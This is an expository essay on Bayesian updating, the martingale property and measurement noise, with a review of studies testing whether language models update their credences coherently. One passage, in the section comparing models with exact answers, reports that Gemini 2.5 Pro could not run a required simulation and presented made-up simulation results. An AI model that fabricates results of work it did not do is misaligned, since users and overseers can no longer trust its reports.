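Σ P(E) × P(H | E) = Σ P(H and E) = P(H).

A Bayesian's expected future credence equals their present credence, which is called the martingale property. In the example with bags of 70% and 30% red chips, a Bayesian who has seen one red chip has a credence of 0.7 in the mostly red bag. The next chip will be red with probability 0.58, which would raise the credence to 0.845, or black with probability 0.42, which would return it to 0.5. The fall would be larger than the rise but is less likely, and the expected credence is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.7.

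A researcher can test an agent for this property without knowing how strong the evidence was. Over many questions, the change in credence should not depend on the starting credence. If high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the agent's updating is self-reinforcing. The test assumes that the agent's expectations about the evidence are accurate and that nobody selects the evidence for the side it supports. An agent shown only contrary evidence will predictably lower its credence even if it updates correctly.

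Passing the test doesn't show that an agent moves far enough. Suppose someone always moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires. The average change they expect is half of zero, so they still pass. The fault appears only when we compare their credences with what happens. After one red chip, this person is at 0.6 instead of 0.7. The next chip is red 58% of the time, so their credence rises to 0.608 on average. Conservatism therefore shows up as a slow drift in the direction of evidence they have already seen.

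Augenblick and colleagues applied a related test to data from a sports betting market and from options on the S&P 500 share index. They measured movement as the squared change in a probability, and uncertainty as the probability multiplied by one minus itself. For a Bayesian, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. The first poker chip moves the credence from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, so movement is 0.04, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.21. In the market data, prices moved too much long before the outcome, when news tends to be weak, and generally moved too little close to the outcome.

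Random error can make a Bayesian look overreactive, but it cannot make movement too small. If each recorded probability contains an independent error with variance v, expected movement rises by 2v while the expected fall in uncertainty stays the same.

### Reversion that comes from measurement

Error in the measured starting credence has another effect, which can make an agent seem to keep returning to moderate views. Let b be the true starting credence and u the true change. The researcher measures b + e₁ before the evidence and b + u + e₂ after it, so the measured change is

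u + e₂ − e₁.

Now suppose the researcher fits a straight line that predicts this change from the measured starting credence, b + e₁. The slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the starting measurement. The martingale property makes u uncorrelated with b, and the errors are unrelated to everything else. The only term that the two quantities share is e₁, which has a minus sign in the change. The slope is therefore

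−Var(e) / (Var(b) + Var(e)),

where Var(e) is the variance of the error in the starting measurement.

Suppose credences vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope is then −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01), or −0.2. A belief that first measures 0.3 above the average will appear to fall by 0.06 on average, even if the agent has received no evidence, because a high measurement tends to include positive error that doesn't carry over to the second measurement. Error in the second measurement adds scatter but leaves the expected slope unchanged.

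This can bias a study of entrenchment in either direction. If the researcher selects an agent's most confident answers and presents contrary evidence, the expected fall makes the agent look more open-minded than it is. If the evidence is favourable, the same fall cancels part of the true rise and looks like resistance. Error can also hide self-reinforcing updating. With the variances above, an agent whose credences move away from the average by a quarter of their distance from it would show a slope of zero.

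Averaging several starting measurements reduces the problem. With four, the error variance drops to 0.0025 and the slope shrinks to about −0.06. A better method is to measure the starting credence twice, using one measurement to predict the change and the other to calculate it. The predictor and the calculated change then share no measurement error, so a Bayesian's expected slope is zero.

### Telling noise from entrenchment

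Several checks distinguish a noisy Bayesian from a reasoner with an entrenched belief. In the table, the entrenched reasoner is otherwise coherent and reports its credences accurately.

| Check | Noisy Bayesian | Entrenched belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question many times and average the answers | Random scatter disappears, but any pull towards 0.5 remains | The belief still moves little |
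| Give equally strong evidence about unrelated claims with the same starting credence | Reports on all the claims fall short alike | Only the entrenched belief moves little |
| Calculate sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms | Average of zero | Zero |
| Calculate sums with extra positive terms | Average of d or 2d | Zero |
| Present fresh contrary evidence on another occasion | Errors in a new random direction | The same belief resists again |

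The first check is less decisive than it sounds, because repetition removes only the random part of the error. Someone who misreads a tenth of their memories will report 0.26 for a credence of 0.2 on average, however often a researcher asks. The researcher has to estimate d from the sums that don't cancel and then reverse the compression:

b = (r − d) / (1 − 2d).

With d = 0.1, this correction turns 0.26 and 0.74 back into 0.2 and 0.8. If the corrected change in one belief is still too small while others change as they should, noise is a poor explanation. The belief may be entrenched, or the agent may hold a background assumption that makes the evidence weaker than the researcher supposed. Instead of correcting for noise, a researcher can use a measure in which the compression cancels, such as the ratio of slopes in the coin experiments.

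The sums can also be misleading because, as Zhu and Griffiths point out, an agent that answers 0.5 to everything produces the same pattern as human judgements. Its four-term sum is zero and its three-term sum is 0.5, so it looks like a reasoner with an extremely high error rate when it may not be reasoning about the events at all. Researchers should check that the answers vary sensibly with the question before interpreting the sums.

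Noise may also differ between topics. A person might have fewer memories of one kind of event, or find compound claims harder to judge, and either could make their reports on those claims move less. Under the sampler, such reports should also be more erratic, since fewer samples mean more scatter as well as more compression. But steady answers don't rule out misreading. If someone misreads a tenth of 1,000 memories, their answers vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.01, but the large number of memories doesn't weaken the pull towards 0.5. The value of d therefore has to come from claims of the same kind as the one under test.

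A noisy Bayesian can have entrenched beliefs too. With d = 0.1, ten heads in a row would raise the average report from 0.5 to 0.83 for an untested coin, but only to 0.504 for a coin that has already landed heads in half of 1,000 tosses. Noise shrinks both changes by a fifth, but the change for the untested coin is still 84 times as large.

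## Whether language models update like noisy Bayesians

Early evidence suggested that language models might update like noisy Bayesians. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as "rainy" and "cold" on a random day in England. The answers broke the rules of probability in the same pattern as people's. Sums that should equal zero stayed near zero when they added and subtracted equal numbers of probabilities, and rose above zero when they didn't. Larger models deviated less from the rules. When a model answered the same question five times, its answers varied most near 0.5, as people's do.

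The results fit both accounts of the noise, one in which memories are misread and one in which small samples are combined with a prior. But none of the models received new evidence, so the experiment couldn't show how they update. It also tested only averages over many events. Repeating a question should remove random scatter, but for some newer models much of the error remains.

### Errors that stay with the question

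Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability. One item asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. A gazette has reported that it won't, and its track record gives some indication of whether it is a careful source. The correct probability that the gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is

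0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The gap between them, called the residual, is measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). A model that got all the other answers right but gave 0.37 as its direct answer would have a residual of 0.28.

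Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting inconsistency. Random error changes an item's residual between wordings, so averaging across the three removes most of it. The persistent residual is the typical size of what is left after correcting for the remaining noise.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
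| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of the implied ones. GLM 5.3 looks roughly like a noisy Bayesian, since most of its inconsistency changed with the wording. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean residual, but much more of its inconsistency persisted across wordings. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku, the persistent part varied from item to item with little consistent direction, so no single correction would remove it. Independent noise doesn't predict this persistent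 inconsistency. The intervals are wide because the estimates rest on only 83 comparisons per model.

A noisy Bayesian can still have a persistent residual if its reports are pulled towards 0.5. If every report, including the conditional ones, follows the earlier formula with d = 0.1, the direct answer for the textile plant becomes 0.346 and the implied answer 0.335, a residual of only 0.05. But if a hidden fact has a probability of 0.9 and raises the answer from 0.1 to 0.9, the residual is 0.26, as large as those in the table. Under this explanation, the direct answer should always be further than the implied one from the midpoint between the two conditional answers. Checking the sign of the residual on each item would show how much of the inconsistency comes from this pull towards 0.5.

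A betting test gives a tighter limit on compression, at least for one model. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treated models' probabilities as prices and calculated the largest profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. This profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. They divided a stock's possible returns on the next trading day into four bands. For each stock and date, they asked about all 14 combinations of bands, each in a separate conversation.

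In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 that a return would fall in each of two neighbouring bands, which sum to 0.7833, but a probability of 0.8167 that it would fall in either. At these odds, a gambler who buys a bet on each band and sells a bet on the two combined, each paying a third of a unit if it wins, gains (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.011, whatever happens.

The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. If an agent's reports followed the compression formula with d = 0.1, its probabilities for the four bands would sum to 1.2, so selling it a quarter-unit bet on each band would guarantee a profit of 0.05, half of d. Random error would only increase the average profit. GPT-OSS-120B's d was therefore at most about 0.004, so it showed almost none of the human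 pull towards 0.5 on these questions.

Its remaining errors weren't very random either. 95% of its answers were identical across five attempts, and averaging the attempts improved coherence only modestly. But small, irrelevant changes to the prompt had large effects. Incoherence rose when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and rose much more when they mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A researcher who only repeated the same prompt would conclude that the language model had hardly any noise. Its error depends on the exact question and the text around it, whereas the noisy Bayesian model assumes a new error each time.

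Asking related questions together nearly eliminates the inconsistency. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one reply, the guaranteed profit fell to about what rounding would produce. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar effect for questions about future events. When three models answered related questions in separate chats, a gambler could exploit more than half of the sets of answers in nearly every comparison. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

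Coherence within a chat is a fairly easy test, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them. But the results matter for which system holds a belief. The answers in a single conversation often fit something close to one set of credences, while answers from separate conversations with the same weights often don't.

### Drift during reasoning

Inconsistent answers are compatible with unbiased updating, which needs a separate test. A Bayesian's credences have the martingale property, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of a change from the starting credence. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this while models reasoned, by fitting the line

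change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × starting credence + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive score indicates self-reinforcing updating, which He and colleagues call "belief entrenchment", and a negative score indicates that credences tend to return towards the average.

The study tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. Each model worked under three conditions: no special instructions, a prompt to think critically, and a prompt to argue only for its existing view. This gave 18 settings for each domain and method.

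| Domain | Chain of thought: average score | Chain of thought: positive scores | Debate: average score | Debate: positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 18 of 18 | −0.01 | 6 of 18 |
| Contested opinions | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper decisions | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 18 of 18 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and most differed significantly from zero. With debate, 41 were positive but only 15 were significant, none of them in forecasting. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so at a score of 0.04, a credence that starts 0.3 above the average should rise by only 0.012. If this drift continued for ten steps, the distance from the average would grow from 0.3 to 0.44.

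Independent measurement noise can't explain the positive scores, because it pushes the slope below zero. If this noise were the only measurement error, the published scores would understate the true drift.

But the errors may not be independent. He and his colleagues gave the models' written reasoning to another model, usually GPT-4o, and asked it for its own credence after each step, as an outside observer. They didn't ask the original models for their credences. The judge received all the steps in one prompt, with instructions to consider only the current and earlier steps for each rating. If it didn't fully follow those instructions, its first rating already reflected some of the later steps.

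Such a leak could create a positive score from nothing. Suppose true starting credences have a standard deviation of 0.2, and that a Bayesian's changes are unrelated to them, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the first rating already includes a fifth of the coming change, the rating will be too high before a rise and too low before a fall. The expected slope is then

(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1²) / (0.2² + 0.2² × 0.1²) = 0.04,

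which is the average score in forecasting. These figures are invented, and the leak may be smaller or absent. Other judges, including two people, gave ratings that correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88, but they did the same task and could have made the same mistake. A judge that saw only one more step each time would settle the matter.

The prompt that told models to argue only for their existing view should have raised the score. In forecasting, it raised the average chain-of-thought score from 0.03 to 0.06. In paper decisions, however, the average fell from 0.09 to about zero, and all three negative scores came from this prompt, possibly because the reasoning usually ended at the same verdict. Low starting credences would then have had the furthest to rise, giving a negative slope even though the arguments were one-sided. So the score can miss a strong bias that affects every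 question alike.

Across combinations of model, prompt and method, drift scores further from zero went with larger forecast errors, measured by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. At a chain-of-thought score of about 0.04, the fitted forecasts were worse than answering 0.5 to every question. He and colleagues found no such link for paper decisions, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions. They controlled for differences such as the choice of model and prompt, but this is a correlation between settings, so something else could cause both the drift and the poor forecasts.

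More fundamentally, the models may not have been updating at all, since they received no new evidence while they reasoned. An ideal Bayesian would already have drawn every conclusion from the available information. A real reasoner has to work out the consequences of what it knows, and its credence can reasonably change as it does so, though it shouldn't expect the change to go in a particular direction. But if its quick first answers are too cautious, more thought should on average make them more extreme, and the score will be positive because the later answers are better. In He and colleagues' data, reasoning moved credences slightly towards the truth on average, even if greater drift accompanied worse forecasts.

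### Overreaction to new results

When new evidence does arrive, models can err in the opposite direction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best combination of ingredients or conditions in problems such as designing proteins and running chemical reactions. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments and received real results from an existing dataset. Each round, a judge model read its reasoning and estimated how likely it considered each option, such as a particular solvent, to be part of the best combination.

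Akke and colleagues corrected for noise in these estimates. When they simulated a perfect Bayesian and added noise at the level they had estimated for the judge, its Martingale Score was −0.035, when it should have been zero. Using the credence from one round earlier to estimate the slope brought the score to 0.002.

Even after the correction, the models' scores were negative in every round. Their credences also moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, which is another sign of overreaction. The first batch of results moved credences about three times as far as later batches did, which suggests the models quickly replaced most of their initial beliefs.

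In some runs, the researchers removed the chemistry and gave the options meaningless labels, such as car brands and birds. The models overreacted about as much, even though they had no relevant knowledge to overwrite. They also kept proposing combinations close to those already listed in the prompt. When a version with access to a statistical tool no longer saw that list, its choices became more exploratory. The prompt's contents seem to influence the models too much.

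The correction assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated from one round to the next. If the judge slightly overrates the same solvent for a few rounds before the error fades, part of the false overreaction will remain. The judge may also infer a change of belief when a model is only exploring, for example by testing one solvent and then another. Akke and colleagues did check that the judge often gave substantial probability to options the model hadn't selected, and estimates based on the selections themselves also showed overreaction.

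### Comparison with exact answers

The Martingale Score can't show whether a model moved far enough. For that, a researcher needs to know the correct answer. Filbry and colleagues built a set of invented worlds, called ProteinWorld, in which they could calculate it. A protein belongs to one of eight classes, and up to six experiments provide clues about which. The prompt gives the model the starting probabilities, all the relevant distributions and the results so far, and the model returns a probability for each class. The measure of error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

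Σ p × log(p / q),

where p is the exact probability of a class and q is the model's. It is zero only if the two agree on every class. If the exact probabilities of two classes are 0.9 and 0.1 and the model answers 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23.

Without written reasoning, all five open-weight models were far from the exact answers after only a few experiments. The newer ones often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, the three models that support it came close to the exact answers after any number of experiments. They applied Bayes' rule correctly, and their few errors were in arithmetic.

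A harder version had no exact formula, so it required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but couldn't run one, and it reported made-up simulation results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave almost exact answers.

The divergence combines random scatter with bias, so it doesn't distinguish a noisy Bayesian from a biased one. But the results do show that some language models can apply Bayes' rule. With enough steps and the right tools, fairly small models did so nearly perfectly when the prompt stated every probability they needed.

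### Weak, misleading and irrelevant evidence

In ordinary problems, the model has to decide how strong a piece of evidence is. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used evidence from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, played the court and decided after each of three rounds whether to convict. Some saw the evidence most favourable to the prosecution first and others saw it last. In principle, the order shouldn't matter once a model has seen all the evidence.

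Cheng and colleagues report that conviction rates dropped sharply when strong evidence came first and weak evidence followed, even when the prompt told the models to update like Bayesians. They interpret this as a primacy bias, in which early evidence leads a model to discount later evidence. That interpretation seems to fit poorly, because discounting the later evidence would leave the conviction rate where it was.

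Averaging would explain the drop better. Suppose the court starts at even odds, one witness multiplies the odds of guilt by 9, and a weaker witness then multiplies them by 1.5. The probability of guilt should rise from 0.90 to 0.93. A model that averages the probabilities each witness would support alone, 0.90 and 0.60, ends at 0.75. Qwen-2.5-7B did something like this with film reviews. But averaging alone would not make the order of the evidence matter after the last round, so it can't be the full explanation.

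The drop may also be partly justified. Sometimes the final evidence pointed towards innocence, which should make conviction less likely. A court could also reason that a prosecutor who turns to weak evidence has nothing stronger left. Both responses are Bayesian, given suitable background assumptions about the evidence and the person presenting it.

The same difficulty affects an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), which gave the models questions together with helpful, misleading or irrelevant evidence. Helpful evidence raised their stated confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence should have left it unchanged, but on science questions GPT-3.5's confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and GPT-4o's from 0.93 to 0.86. Misleading evidence had mixed effects. On mathematics problems, incorrect working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to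 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

For that last result, the researchers measured confidence in whichever answer the model gave after reading the evidence, so what looks like a gross failure to update may not be one. A model that accepts the wrong working and switches answers can become more confident in its new answer while losing confidence in the old one. To test Bayes' rule, the researchers would have had to track the model's credence in one fixed answer. The effect of irrelevant evidence is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule, and it resembles the effect of mentioning coffee in the stock experiment.

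### Stated and internal credence

All these experiments rely on what a model writes, which might not match its internal credences. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared written answers with internal credences in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one game, the model played repeatedly against an opponent of one of two types, each with its own habits. They trained a probe on the model's activations to estimate the probability of each type, and separately asked the model for its view.

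They then compared each change in credence, measured in log-odds, with the change Bayes' rule required. If one type of opponent plays action A 70% of the time and the other 30%, every A should change the log-odds by 0.85. In the early rounds, changes in the internal credence followed Bayes' rule much more closely than changes in the stated one. Both became less accurate as the game went on. By round 10, the internal credence's correlation with the correct changes had fallen to less than half its original value. In Llama, the internal changes were about the right size at first but later too small.

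A constant amount of compression would make the reported changes shrink even if the model kept updating in the same way, so the shrinking doesn't show that the model has stopped responding to evidence. Take a noisy Bayesian with d = 0.02. When the first A raises its credence from 0.5 to 0.7, the reported change in log-odds is 96% of the actual change. Once the opponent has played A three more times than B, another A raises the credence from 0.93 to 0.97, and the reported change is only 71% of the actual one. An experimenter should therefore compare changes that start from the same credence.

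Compression doesn't explain why the probe could recover the opponent's first and most recent actions from Llama's activations more easily than those in between. A Bayesian playing against an opponent with fixed habits should count every action equally. If the model's credence depends on what it can easily recover, evidence from the middle of a long conversation will count for too little.

The probe may also overstate how much information the model uses. Sobotka and colleagues trained the probe to predict the opponent's true type, so it measures how much information about the opponent is available in the activations. The models used this information poorly. In a simpler version of the game, they would have earned more in about 95% of games by choosing the best response to the credence that the probe found.

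### Why the results disagree

Models may have reinforced their existing views in one experiment and overreacted in another partly because the information came from different sources. In the experiment by He and colleagues, models generated their own arguments, and a model that leans one way can easily write more arguments for that side. In the experiment by Akke and colleagues, models received results that they couldn't choose after the fact. Debate is an intermediate case, because a copy of the model has to argue the other side. With debate, the drift disappeared in forecasting but not in paper decisions, so having an opponent doesn't always prevent it.

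The Martingale Score depends on a model's starting credences as well as on how it updates them. Suppose a model's final credences are always exactly right. If its first credences were a fifth too close to the average, the score would be +0.25. If they were a quarter too far from it, the score would be −0.2. So a model with cautious first credences would appear to reinforce its views, and one with overconfident first credences would appear to overreact, even if both handled the evidence perfectly. To tell whether a score reflects the starting credences or the updating, a researcher would have to check how often the first credences were right before looking at how they changed.

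Newer models do better on some of these tests, but the year of release isn't the main difference. In tests by He and colleagues of models from 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek R1, the one trained to reason at length, drifted significantly less than the others. But the models that overreacted to chemistry results were newer and also wrote out their reasoning. In Potash's tests, the two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, and longer reasoning about the same question didn't make a model's answers more consistent.

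The results divide more clearly by whether the prompt states the probabilities. Models that reasoned in writing were nearly exact in ProteinWorld, which specified everything, and in the coin experiments, which only required counting. All seven of Potash's models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler items that gave every number. Their residuals generally grew when the prompt used words such as "usually", and were largest for most models when those words appeared in a chain of linked claims. The chemistry experiments did not specify how strongly one good result should count in favour of a solvent.

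When a prompt leaves out the likelihoods, the model has to supply them from its background assumptions. Potash's results suggest that several models supply slightly different likelihoods each time a prompt presents the problem from a new angle. Such a model might calculate correctly from its assumptions in each conversation and still look incoherent across several. In the noisy Bayesian account, the error occurs when a stable credence is reported. For these models, at least some of the error seems to arise earlier, when the model interprets the evidence.
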